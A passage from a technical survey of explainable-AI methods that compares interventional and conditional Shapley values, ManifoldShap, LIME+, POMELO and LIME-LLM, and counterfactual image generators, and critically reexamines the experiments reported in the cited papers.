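| Boston Housing, support vector machine | 29% | 6.1% |
| Recidivism, random forest | 81% | 26.6% |

The average share of 0.05% for Iris is probably a misprint for 5%. A later experiment in the same paper uses Iris inputs with a share above 25%, and even one of those would raise the average well above 0.05%.

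The percentages in the middle column are high partly because a single pocket is enough to count, and partly because inputs far from the other class get larger balls, which have more room for pockets. The right-hand column is a better guide to how often a random search would go wrong.

Counterfactual generators did better than a random search. Laugel and colleagues tried three of them on inputs where more than a quarter of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. Growing Spheres, which searches outwards from the input as Local Surrogate does, returned a justified counterfactual 94% of the time on the recidivism data but only 63% of the time on Iris. For a modified version of LORE, the rates were 98% and 70%. A surrogate fitted around an unjustified counterfactual will describe the pocket that contains it.

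Laugel and colleagues suggest that generators that accept a longer distance are better at avoiding pockets. For example, HCLS searches within a distance limit for the input with the highest probability of the other class, and it did at least as well as Growing Spheres on every dataset.

A justified counterfactual can still be unrealistic. A logistic regression never produces an unjustified one, because each of its classes occupies a single connected region, but that region may include applicants with negative incomes. An auditor looking for faults in the model would also want to know about counterfactuals that are valid but unjustified, because the bank would approve the loan if a real applicant fell into the pocket.

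### The case for unrealistic queries

One objection to avoiding unrealistic samples is that a model is a function, so its output for an unrealistic input is as much a fact about it as any other output. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) defend this position using the theory of causation in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. They distinguish the facts about a person from the numbers that someone enters into the model. Income and credit history may affect each other in the world, but a clerk can enter any combination of the two, and only the entered numbers cause the output.

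Someone who wants to know what an entry does should therefore change it and leave the others alone. In SHAP, this means filling in the unknown features without regard to the known ones. The two ways of calculating the expected output for a set $S$ of known features are

$$v_{\mathrm{int}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr],\qquad v_{\mathrm{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

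where $\bar S$ is the set of unknown features. The interventional version, $v_{\mathrm{int}}$, draws them from their ordinary distribution and gives off-manifold values. The conditional version, $v_{\mathrm{cond}}$, draws them from cases that match the known features and gives on-manifold values. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version and treated the interventional one as a convenient approximation. Janzing and colleagues reply that the approximation was right all along, and that attempts to bring it closer to the conditional version make SHAP worse.

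Their main example is a model that outputs $x_1$, applied to data in which $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal and are 0 or 1 equally often. At the input (1,1), the output is 0.5 above average. Under the conditional version, learning that $x_2=1$ before knowing $x_1$ raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1, because $x_1$ must also be 1. Learning it after $x_1$ adds nothing. SHAP averages these contributions of 0.5 and 0, so $x_2$ gets 0.25, half the credit, even though the model ignores it. Under the interventional version, setting $x_2$ to 1 doesn't change the distribution of $x_1$, so $x_2$ scores zero.

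Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, formalize this as the Dummy axiom, under which a feature that never affects the model's output must get a score of zero. Their linear model, trained on records of 442 diabetes patients, used only three of the ten features, but the conditional version also gave non-zero scores to the other seven. A regulator who saw such a score for sex or ethnicity might wrongly conclude that the bank's model takes that feature as an input.

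Conditional scores also depend on how one estimates the distribution. The simplest estimate averages the outputs of all training cases that share the known values. With continuous features, often no other case shares even one value exactly, so only the original case is left once any feature is known. The first feature in each ordering then gets all the credit, and averaging over orderings gives every feature the same score. Sundararajan and Najmi tried to fix this by including similar cases, but found that the scores changed with the definition of "similar". *ExplainerPFN* (2026) notes more generally that conditional methods inherit the density estimator's errors.

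Interventional answers are also useful for practical reasons. The model can receive inputs that the training data didn't contain, because applicants make typing errors and a bank may start lending to people unlike its earlier customers. A conditional explanation can change when the population changes, even if the model stays the same.

People may find interventional explanations easier to follow. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts rated several kinds of Shapley values. The kind they found clearest draws each unknown feature separately, which makes unrealistic combinations even more common. Their ratings are evidence that these explanations seem plausible to people, but not that they are faithful to the model.

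### Explaining the model or the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that neither interventional nor conditional values are right in general. They recommend the former for explaining a particular model and the latter for learning about the world that produced the data, and give an example of each.

In the first example, a logistic regression predicted whether LendingClub borrowers would default. For each applicant, Chen and colleagues ranked the features by Shapley value and set them to their averages one after another in that order. The predicted log-odds of default fell much further with the interventional ranking than with the conditional one. In the second example, they took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of those genes. They trained a linear model that tends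 to pick one gene from each correlated group. The conditional ranking identified more of the 40 genes than the interventional one because it also gave weight to genes that the model had left out.

The loan result was guaranteed in advance, because setting a feature to its average in a linear model changes the log-odds by exactly its interventional Shapley value, so no other ranking can lower them faster. Janzing and colleagues' numerical tests have the same limitation. They compared both kinds of Shapley values with a feature's coefficient times its distance from the average, which is the interventional value by definition. Frye and colleagues' outlier experiment favors the other kind, since its correct answer comes from the data. These experiments illustrate what each kind measures, but can't establish which one a user should want.

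There is better evidence that conditional values describe the data. Frye and colleagues trained a random forest to predict whether a person had used LSD, based on ten yes-or-no answers about other drugs. They also trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 possible subsets of answers and measured how much accuracy each answer added on average. These gains agreed with the average conditional values of the first forest. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) accordingly treats extrapolation beyond the data as a real drawback, rather than a modelling convenience, when the goal is to learn what information a feature carries.

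Conditional values can even reveal something about a feature that the model doesn't use. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on health-survey data to predict death within five years, leaving out body-mass index. When they included body-mass index in the explanation, it got a substantial share of the credit because it is correlated with features such as waist circumference. Because the total credit is fixed, the other features' scores fell. They suggest that including an unused feature in this way could help detect a model that relies indirectly on a sensitive attribute, though they note that a simple correlation analysis could too.

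The interventional side has the better argument about what "the model uses this feature" means. If a model ignores a feature, an explanation of the model should not credit it. But an interventional score can still be unhelpful. In the two-income example, SHAP correctly describes how the function behaves over all the pairs it tried, most of which will never occur. The applicant wants to know why one application was refused, and a score of −0.02 for this year's income explains that poorly. The dispute is less serious for linear models, because they respond to each feature in the same way everywhere.

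Sarpong and Commey note that the two versions agree only when the features are independent, and recommend that anyone who publishes Shapley values state which version they used. Anyone who runs a counterfactual test should likewise report whether the altered inputs had to be realistic, since this can change whether a feature passes.

### Restricting interventions to realistic inputs

Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, propose a compromise called ManifoldShap. Two of them had also written the defence of interventional values with Janzing. ManifoldShap sets the known features and draws the others independently, as before, but ignores any combination that falls outside a chosen region $\mathcal Z$:

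$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S),\;X\in\mathcal Z\bigr]$$

The $do$ means that someone sets the features instead of observing them. The region can be wherever the data's density exceeds a threshold, or the smallest region that contains, say, 99.9% of the data. In practice, a second classifier estimates whether each combination of features is in the region.

In the two-income example, suppose the region contains every pair of incomes that differ by at most 0.5. For the applicant with both incomes at −1, ManifoldShap changes the score of this year's income from −0.02 to −0.54 and the score of last year's income from −0.98 to −0.46. This removes the effect of the impossible pairs. But fixing one income now limits what the other can be, so last year's income still gets almost half the credit, even though the model never uses it inside the region.

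Taufiq and colleagues found a similar trade-off with two features whose correlation was 0.85. They computed Shapley values at 500 points for a function that outputs $x_1$. They then repeated this for a function that also depends on $x_2$, but only outside the region holding 99.9% of the data. The table shows how often $x_2$ got the larger score.

| Version of SHAP | Function ignores x2 | Function uses x2 outside the region |
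|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0% | More than 50% |
| ManifoldShap | 4% | About 10% |

Conditional values ranked $x_2$ first at more than 30% of the points even when the function ignored it. ManifoldShap did much better, and it was far less sensitive than interventional values to the function's behavior outside the region. Its results should not have changed at all if the region were known perfectly, so the rise from 4% to 10% probably comes from errors in estimating the region or the averages.

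Enlarging the region brings ManifoldShap closer to interventional values and makes its scores depend less on correlations in the data, but it also admits more unusual inputs. Taufiq and colleagues used the interventional values of the original function as the correct answer, so their comparison doesn't show how large the region should be for a user who prefers conditional values.

### Training the model on the altered inputs

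Another way to avoid arbitrary outputs is to train the model on the kinds of input the explainer will use. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, make this one of two conditions for a faithful explanation. The first condition, which they call agreement, is that the scores must predict what happens when someone alters the input. The second, validity, is that the alterations must belong to a "training-supported intervention family", meaning that the model has been trained on such inputs or regularised to handle them. This sense of validity is different from the validity of a counterfactual.

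By this standard, replacing words with random ones or with a placeholder absent from the model's training data is not a valid test. Madsen and colleagues built a language model, Steerling-8B, that learns by restoring text with a randomly chosen share of its words or word fragments masked. To measure how much a word matters, they mask it and record how far the output changes. The model's training included millions of partly masked texts, so a masked word is not unusual input. A review classifier trained in the same way would have learned to interpret fragments like "food good not".

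A bank could apply the idea by training its model on applications with random entries blanked out. This wouldn't help an outside auditor testing a model already in use, and it would only help with tests that delete entries. A counterfactual test that raises an applicant's income and changes nothing else could still produce an application unlike any in the training data.

Training on incomplete inputs also brings back the conditional version in another form, because the model learns to make the best prediction it can from the entries that remain. If last year's income is available, the model can infer this year's almost exactly. Deleting either income alone would then hardly change the score, even if income decided the case. As in the OR pattern, the tester would have to delete both incomes together to find out that they matter.

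## Generating realistic samples and comparing the results with human judgement

An explainer can't change how a trained model responds to fragments like "food good not", but it can give such samples less influence on the explanation if it has a way to measure how unusual a sample is. Alternatively, it can replace them with realistic samples from a generative model, which has learned from real images or texts to produce new ones.

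### Scaling down the output for unusual samples

When LIME explains an image classifier, it divides the picture into segments and hides a random selection of them, for instance behind grey. Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, add an inlier score to this procedure and call the result LIME+. The score estimates how likely it is that an altered image comes from the same distribution as the training data. A separate network, trained on that data, measures the image's similarity $h$ to the class it resembles most. The inlier score is

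$$s=\frac{h-h_{\text{grey}}}{h_{\text{original}}-h_{\text{grey}}}$$

where $h_{\text{grey}}$ is the similarity for a completely grey picture and $h_{\text{original}}$ is that for the unaltered one. Values below 0 count as 0, and values above 1 count as 1. If the original has a similarity of 0.8, the grey picture 0.2 and the altered image 0.5, the inlier score is 0.5.

Qiu and colleagues reject the simpler method of discarding every sample below some threshold, because users would struggle to choose the threshold and all samples above it would count equally.

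LIME+ multiplies the model's predicted probability by the inlier score instead of reducing an unusual sample's weight in the regression. If the model returns 0.9 and the score is 0.5, the surrogate has to fit 0.45. Qiu and colleagues justify this as an estimate of the probability that the image both belongs to the class and is realistic. But the sample keeps its full influence, and its lower target now counts as evidence that the hidden segments mattered.

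Suppose a faulty model outputs 0.9 for every image. LIME correctly gives every segment a coefficient of zero. Now suppose the image has ten segments and the inlier score equals the fraction of segments that are visible. LIME+ then fits outputs that fall steadily from 0.9 to 0 as segments disappear, so it gives each segment a coefficient of 0.09. Multiplying the regression weights by the inlier score would avoid this, because the surrogate would still be fitting a constant output.

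Qiu and colleagues made the same correction to RISE, an explainer that sums random masks weighted by the model's output for each masked image. They tested it by deleting the highest-ranked pixels first and averaging the model's output as the deletions went on, so lower scores are better. On Pascal VOC, a set of photographs in 20 classes, the correction made the score worse for both classifiers, from 0.187 to 0.212 and from 0.106 to 0.136. When they also multiplied the outputs in the test by inlier scores, the corrected version scored better, with 0.083 against 0.120 for the original on one classifier and 0.059 against 0.072 on the other. This is weak evidence of an improvement, because the second test uses the same correction as the explainer.

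### Realistic images: POMELO

Generated images don't need such a correction if they are realistic. Ademi, Noppel and Wressnegger (2026), in *POMELO*, replace LIME's hidden segments with new versions of the whole picture. They want the samples to have three properties:

- Distribution alignment: if the original image is realistic, the altered ones are too.
- Diversity: the samples vary in many directions and cross the nearby decision boundaries.
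- Locality: the samples stay close to the original.

A sampler could achieve perfect alignment and locality by always returning the original, but the surrogate would learn nothing from it. Random portraits would be realistic and diverse, but the explanation would no longer be local.

One of POMELO's samplers uses a normalizing flow, a network that converts an image into a list of numbers following a simple bell-shaped distribution and can convert such a list back into an image. POMELO encodes the original as $z$, draws a random code $z^*$, and mixes the two:

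$$\tilde z=(1-\lambda)\odot z+\lambda\odot z^*$$

Here $\odot$ means that each number in the code has its own mixing factor, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.3. On average, a sample's code therefore lies halfway between the original's code and that of a random portrait, which is a loose definition of locality. Decoding $\tilde z$ gives the altered image. Ademi and colleagues chose the settings by hand after looking at the resulting samples.

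The other sampler uses a diffusion model, which turns noise into an image by removing the noise in many small steps. POMELO adds noise to the original image with a fixed procedure that can be reversed almost exactly. It then removes the noise with a little randomness at each step, so the result differs from the original.

Since both samplers alter the entire picture, LIME's record of which segments are present or hidden no longer works. POMELO instead records how much each segment has changed. For segment $i$, the surrogate's input is

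$$r_i=1-\frac{D(x_i,\tilde x_i)}{\max_v D(x_i,v)}$$

where $x_i$ and $\tilde x_i$ are the segment's pixels before and after the change, and $D$ adds up the absolute differences. The value is 1 for an unchanged segment and 0 for the largest possible change. The measure ignores the kind of change. Blond hair that turns grey and blond hair that turns brown can give the same $r_i$, although the classifier responds to them differently.

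### How POMELO compares with hiding segments

Ademi and colleagues explained a network that predicts hair colour or baldness from small portraits of celebrities. They used 800 samples for each explanation. They measured how unusual each sample was by computing the distance between its features and those of real portraits, using features from a network trained on the portraits.

| Images | Distance score (low is realistic) |
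|---|---|
| Flow sampler | 398 |
| Real portraits kept out of training | 413 |
| Diffusion sampler | 415 |
| Segments filled in by a diffusion model | 418 |
| Segments replaced by their mean colour | 423 |
| Segments blurred | 496 |
| Segments replaced by grey | 611 |
| Pictures from an unrelated dataset | 640 |
| Segments replaced by black | 717 |

Portraits with black patches were more unusual than pictures from CIFAR-10, an unrelated dataset. The network also tended to classify these portraits as black-haired, so a surrogate fitted to them would partly reflect the effect of the patches.

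Replacing segments with their mean colour was almost as realistic as the generative methods by this measure, so realism alone can't explain any advantage POMELO has over mean-colour replacement, which gave a poor balance of diversity and locality. Filling in segments with a diffusion model has a different weakness, because the model bases the fill on the rest of the picture. If it replaces half of a person's blond hair, it will probably paint more blond hair, and the replaced half will seem not to matter. Random selection seldom removes all the hair at once. If the hair covers ten segments and each has an even chance of selection, this happens on average once in 1,024 samples.

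Explanations from both samplers overlapped more than LIME's with the image regions people had outlined, and the flow sampler's overlapped most. Ademi and colleagues note that this overlap doesn't show how well an explanation captures the model's decision process. To test that, they replaced the highest-ranked pixels and measured how far the output fell. Explanations built with blurred segments did best when the test blurred pixels, and the same pattern held for grey and other replacements. Ademi and colleagues hesitate to draw conclusions from this test and call for better measures.

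The flow sampler took about 5 seconds to produce 1,000 samples, compared with 2 seconds for LIME's ordinary methods and 35 for the diffusion sampler. Both the flow and diffusion samplers need the model's training data or something very similar, which is a larger obstacle for an outside auditor than the sampling time.

### Realistic text: paraphrases and controlled replacements

For text, a large language model can write the altered samples. LLiMe (Angiulli, De Luca and colleagues, 2025) uses one to paraphrase the input. In *LIME-LLM*, Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) object that a free paraphrase changes vocabulary, word order and tone together. For example, the review "the food was good but the service was not" might become "lovely meal, shame about the waiters". If the classifier's output differs between the two, the surrogate can't isolate which change was responsible.

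Their own method, also called LIME-LLM, limits what the language model may change.

1. Mask: choose which words to replace. Each sample has its own mask, and each mask produces only one sample.
2. Fill: have the language model write new words in the masked positions and leave every other word exactly as it was.
3. Query and fit: continue as in LIME, with a one for each original word and a zero for each replacement.

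The language model writes all 20 samples for an input in response to a single prompt. For half of them, which Mihaila and colleagues call neutral fills, it has to choose replacements that preserve the predicted label. For the other half, the boundary fills, it has to push the prediction towards a different label. If it masks "terrible" in "a terrible film with a clever plot", a neutral fill might be "dreadful" and a boundary fill "wonderful". Language models tend to choose a fluent near-synonym even when they should reverse the meaning, so the prompt forbids synonyms for important words in boundary fills.

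A boundary fill is a counterfactual only if it changes the classifier's prediction, and Mihaila and colleagues don't report how often this happened. A fill that doesn't change the prediction is still useful to the surrogate, because the surrogate learns from the probability, but the explanation may then be based on fewer boundary crossings than the even split suggests.

Mihaila and colleagues' method explained 150 sentences in 58 minutes with 150 calls to a language model, while LLiMe needed 3,550 calls and 11 hours. But a sentence of 25 words needs 25 coefficients, and 20 samples are too few to determine them separately. Many sets of coefficients will fit equally well, and the penalty in the regression determines which set is chosen.

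### How the mix of fills changes the coefficient

LIME-LLM's surrogate sees only whether a word is the original or a replacement. It doesn't see whether the replacement was neutral or opposing, so the coefficient averages over both. Suppose the classifier gives the original sentence a probability of 0.95. When only one word changes, neutral fills give 0.9 and opposing fills give 0.1. With an even mix, the average output after replacement is 0.5, and the word's effect is

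$$0.95-(0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.1)=0.45$$

If 80% of the fills are neutral, the average rises to 0.74 and the effect falls to 0.21. The effect is 0.69 if only 20% are neutral, even though the classifier is the same in all three cases.

LIME's coefficients also depend on how it samples, but the user at least knows that "absent" means deleted. With LIME-LLM, the meaning of "replaced" depends on the mix of fills the method has produced. The weights alter this mix further, because LIME-LLM weights each sample by its similarity to the original sentence, measured partly by shared words and partly by meaning. If neutral fills have a weight of 0.9 and opposing fills 0.6, an even mix acts like a 60/40 mix, and the effect drops from 0.45 to 0.37.

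This would matter less if the mix were the same for every word, because the ranking would often not change. But when LIME-LLM writes boundary fills, it tends to mask words that already seem important, such as strong sentiment words. Suppose the classifier responds identically to two words. If 80% of the replacements for the first word are opposing, but only 20% of those for the second are, their effects come out as 0.69 and 0.21. The method would then rank the first word higher because it had seemed important beforehand.

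### A comparison with words that people marked

Mihaila and colleagues tested LIME-LLM on 50 sentences from each of three datasets. SST-2 contains movie reviews, HateXplain contains social media posts, and CoLA contains sentences that linguists judge acceptable or unacceptable. A separate BERT classifier handled each task. They compared LIME-LLM with methods including Integrated Gradients, an attribution method that adds up the model's gradients and therefore needs access to its internals.

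The measure was ROC-AUC, also used in the tests of Local Surrogate. Here it measures how often a word that people marked as important gets a higher score than an unmarked one.

| Method | SST-2 | HateXplain | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

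LIME-LLM has the highest score in every column, but its lead over Integrated Gradients on SST-2 is only 0.016, and Mihaila and colleagues give no margin of error for either method. With 50 sentences, a gap of that size could easily be chance. Integrated Gradients did better than LIME-LLM on SST-2 when measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, which puts more emphasis on the words ranked highest. It scored 0.483, compared with 0.455 for SHAP and 0.425 for LIME-LLM.

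LLiMe's result on HateXplain is weak evidence about paraphrasing, because LLiMe failed to produce a valid explanation for 86% of the posts, leaving only about seven. Mihaila and colleagues suspect that the language model's safety filters stopped it from paraphrasing toxic text.

Agreement with the words people marked measures an explanation's plausibility, not its faithfulness to the classifier, as with the human markings used to test SCENE. The difference can be hard to see here because the test includes only sentences that the classifier got right, where the words it relies on are most likely to match the ones people marked.

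A language model can make an explanation agree more with human judgement without making it more faithful to the classifier. The model encodes information about which words people find important, and LIME-LLM uses this information to select what to mask and how to replace it. Mihaila and colleagues also refined LIME-LLM's prompts on development sentences with marked words, but ran LIME with its default settings.

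The labels may not be independent of language models. According to the main text, two people labelled the SST-2 and CoLA test sentences independently, but an appendix describes them as verifying labels that a language model had drafted. If the appendix is right, one language model may have helped write the labels used to evaluate another's output.

### LIME's scores below chance

On CoLA, LIME gave a marked word a lower score than an unmarked one in about three quarters of comparisons (a ROC-AUC of 0.255). Mihaila and colleagues attribute this to broken text, which they say provides no signal about whether a sentence is acceptable. But scores without any signal would give a ROC-AUC of about 0.5, so LIME's scores do contain information about the marked words, in the wrong direction.

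Reversing the sign of every score turns an AUC of $a$ into $1-a$. LIME's AUC would then be 0.745 on CoLA and 0.664 on HateXplain, higher than LIME-LLM's on both.

The signs could be reversed if the scores always described the same class, whatever the classifier predicted. All the CoLA test sentences are unacceptable, so if LIME explained the probability of "acceptable", the word that makes a sentence unacceptable would get a negative score. The HateXplain posts are all hateful or offensive, so explaining "normal" would have the same effect. SST-2 has equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, so always explaining "positive" would give the marked words high scores in one half and low scores in the other. The average would be near 0.5, which is consistent with LIME's score of 0.510.

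The pattern fits all three datasets but doesn't prove that this is what happened. Rerunning LIME to explain the predicted class would settle the question. Until someone does that, the reported improvements over LIME, between 34% and 135%, are not reliable evidence that realistic samples help.

### Changing the language model or the weights

Mihaila and colleagues also ran LIME-LLM with other language models and other ways of weighting the samples. The table gives the ROC-AUC for each version. The first row is the standard version, which uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 and hybrid weights (the average of word overlap and similarity of meaning).

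| Version | SST-2 | HateXplain | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.681 | 0.626 | 0.598 |
| Word overlap only | 0.655 | 0.611 | 0.622 |
| Similarity of meaning only | 0.697 | 0.599 | 0.587 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.578 | 0.550 | 0.578 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.682 | 0.659 | 0.544 |

They conclude that the hybrid weights consistently improve the result, but this is true only on HateXplain. Word overlap alone did better on CoLA, and similarity of meaning alone did better on SST-2. The differences are so small that all three kinds of weight may be equally good.

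The choice of language model mattered more. With GPT-4.1, the score on SST-2 fell by 0.103, well below the score for Integrated Gradients. The classifier and the test sentences didn't change, so the difference comes entirely from how the language models wrote the samples. A user who sees one explanation can't tell how much of it would change with a different language model, but using two language models on the same sentence would give some idea.

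### Realistic changes that alter several features

A generator learns which features go together in its training data and reproduces those associations when it alters an input. Ademi and colleagues give the example of a dataset in which every blond celebrity has blue eyes. Their sampler would always change hair and eyes together, and the explanation would highlight both, even if the classifier used only the hair. They consider this useful for finding spurious correlations in the data.

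Realistic samples don't reveal whether the classifier uses the correlations between features in the dataset. If two segments always change by the same amount, the samples fit any division of the credit between them, as with the perfectly correlated features in the previous section. Changing only the eyes would answer the question, but a blond person with brown eyes would be unrealistic in this dataset.

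*LeapFactual* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) traces the mixing of features to the generator's code, the numbers from which it produces an image. In a picture of a handwritten digit, some features determine which digit it is, and others belong to the writing style. An ordinary generator stores both in the same numbers, so a search that changes these numbers to turn a 9 into a 7 usually alters the handwriting too. LeapFactual learns one transformation that removes the class information and another that puts in a new class. In its tests, counterfactual digits differed from the originals in stroke thickness by 8% on average, compared with 17% for a search through the generator's code.

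Cao and colleagues also offer a version that pushes each counterfactual further, until it looks like a typical member of the new class. They tested these "reliable" counterfactuals as extra training data for a classifier of galaxy shapes trained on only a fifth of the available images. The classifier's accuracy was 81.1% without counterfactuals, 79.7% with ordinary ones labelled with their target class, and 82.4% with reliable ones.

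The ordinary counterfactuals had crossed the classifier's boundary but not the true one, so many of them presumably carried the wrong label. This makes them poor training data but informative about the classifier. If the model calls a picture a 7 while a person still sees a 9, the picture exposes a mistake. Changing the picture further until everyone sees a 7 hides that mistake. A counterfactual can therefore become more realistic and convincing while revealing less about the model.

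### Three conditions for a faithful counterfactual image

Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, require more than realism. For an image $x$, they call a counterfactual $\tilde x$ faithful if it meets three conditions:

- It is a realistic image.
- Realistic images very close to it also belong to the new class, so the change of class doesn't depend on one isolated point.
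- The change is aligned with the decision boundary: $|\cos(x-\tilde x,w)|\approx1$, where $w$ is the direction at right angles to the boundary near $x$.

The second condition excludes tiny pockets, and the third excludes changes irrelevant to the decision. For example, an edit that alters both the hair and the background would be poorly aligned if the classifier ignored the background.

However, the third condition doesn't guarantee that only one feature changes. Suppose a classifier of blond hair relies equally on hair colour and on whether the person looks female, because nearly all the blond people in its training data were women. The direction $w$ then points diagonally between the two features. Changing both by the same amount gives a cosine of 1, while changing only the hair gives about 0.71. The edit that changes both scores higher, which correctly reflects the classifier but leaves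 a viewer unable to tell whether changing hair colour alone would have been enough.

Bender and colleagues saw this with an earlier method, which changed hair colour, gender and makeup in a single edit. Their own method, DiDAE, moves an image's code along one direction at a time, such as hair colour, and no further than the most extreme value found in a set of real images. A diffusion model turns the code back into a picture. The edits are easier to interpret, but when the classifier relies on two features, changing one leaves the other supporting the original class. The prediction then changes about half the time. As with the OR model, a failed edit doesn't show that the feature was irrelevant.

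### Checking the change on a second model

Nobody can check the three conditions directly for a real image classifier, because the set of realistic images is unknown. Bender and colleagues instead train a second classifier to imitate the first, from a different starting point, and ask whether each counterfactual changes its prediction too. An edit that exploits an accident of the first model's weights should fail on the second. The non-adversarial rate is

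$$\mathrm{NA}=\frac{\text{counterfactuals that change both predictions}}{\text{counterfactuals that change the first prediction}}$$

If a generator changes the first model's prediction for 80 of 100 images, and 60 of those changes carry over to the second model, the rate is 75%. Bender and colleagues also report the share of all images for which both predictions change, here 60%, because with the rate alone, a generator that succeeded on only one easy image would get a perfect score.

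The check doesn't detect edits that change several features together. On the blond-hair task, the earlier method, which changed hair, gender and makeup together, had a rate of 95.4%, compared with 82.7% for DiDAE. Both classifiers had learned the same associations, so both responded to the combined changes.

It also misses meaningless patterns that fool every classifier trained on the same data, as Bender and colleagues point out. Another generator, SCE, had a rate of 96.5% on this task, although many of its pictures contained mask-like shapes and textures that don't occur on real faces. Bender and colleagues therefore trust a practical test more, which retrains the classifier on the counterfactuals and measures how much of its error disappears on balanced, real images. On the blond-hair task, DiDAE removed 35.5% of the error and SCE removed 23.4%, though SCE was run only once. On a simpler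 task with synthetic squares, SCE removed 90.6% and DiDAE 77.0%. This test measures how useful the counterfactuals are for repairing a model, which depends partly on the teacher who decides which of them show a mistake.

A change that fails to carry over to the second model may still be a good explanation of the first. If the first model based its decision on an accident of its weights, a faithful counterfactual should reveal this, and there is no reason to expect the same accident in the second model. The check helps someone who wants to know which visible features a classifier relies on, but an auditor looking for faults should keep the counterfactuals that fail it and examine them separately.

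The decoded image must also be checked against the original model, because a change in the code may not appear in the image. Bender and colleagues looked for features that a classifier of fireboats and lifeboats relied on. An approximation of the classifier predicted that moving the code in one direction would change 309 decisions. After decoding the images, they counted a change only if the real classifier's prediction changed and the intended feature had changed in the right way. Only four of the 309 met both conditions. For the direction that adds or removes a fireboat's water jet, 92 of 444 did.

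Even a change that passes may not mean what its label suggests. In a classifier of freight and passenger railway cars, the direction labelled "tracks" produced views down the rails that often contained no railway car, and the classifier classified them as freight cars. These pictures reveal a fault, but someone who read only the label would think the edit had added rails and left the rest of the scene unchanged.
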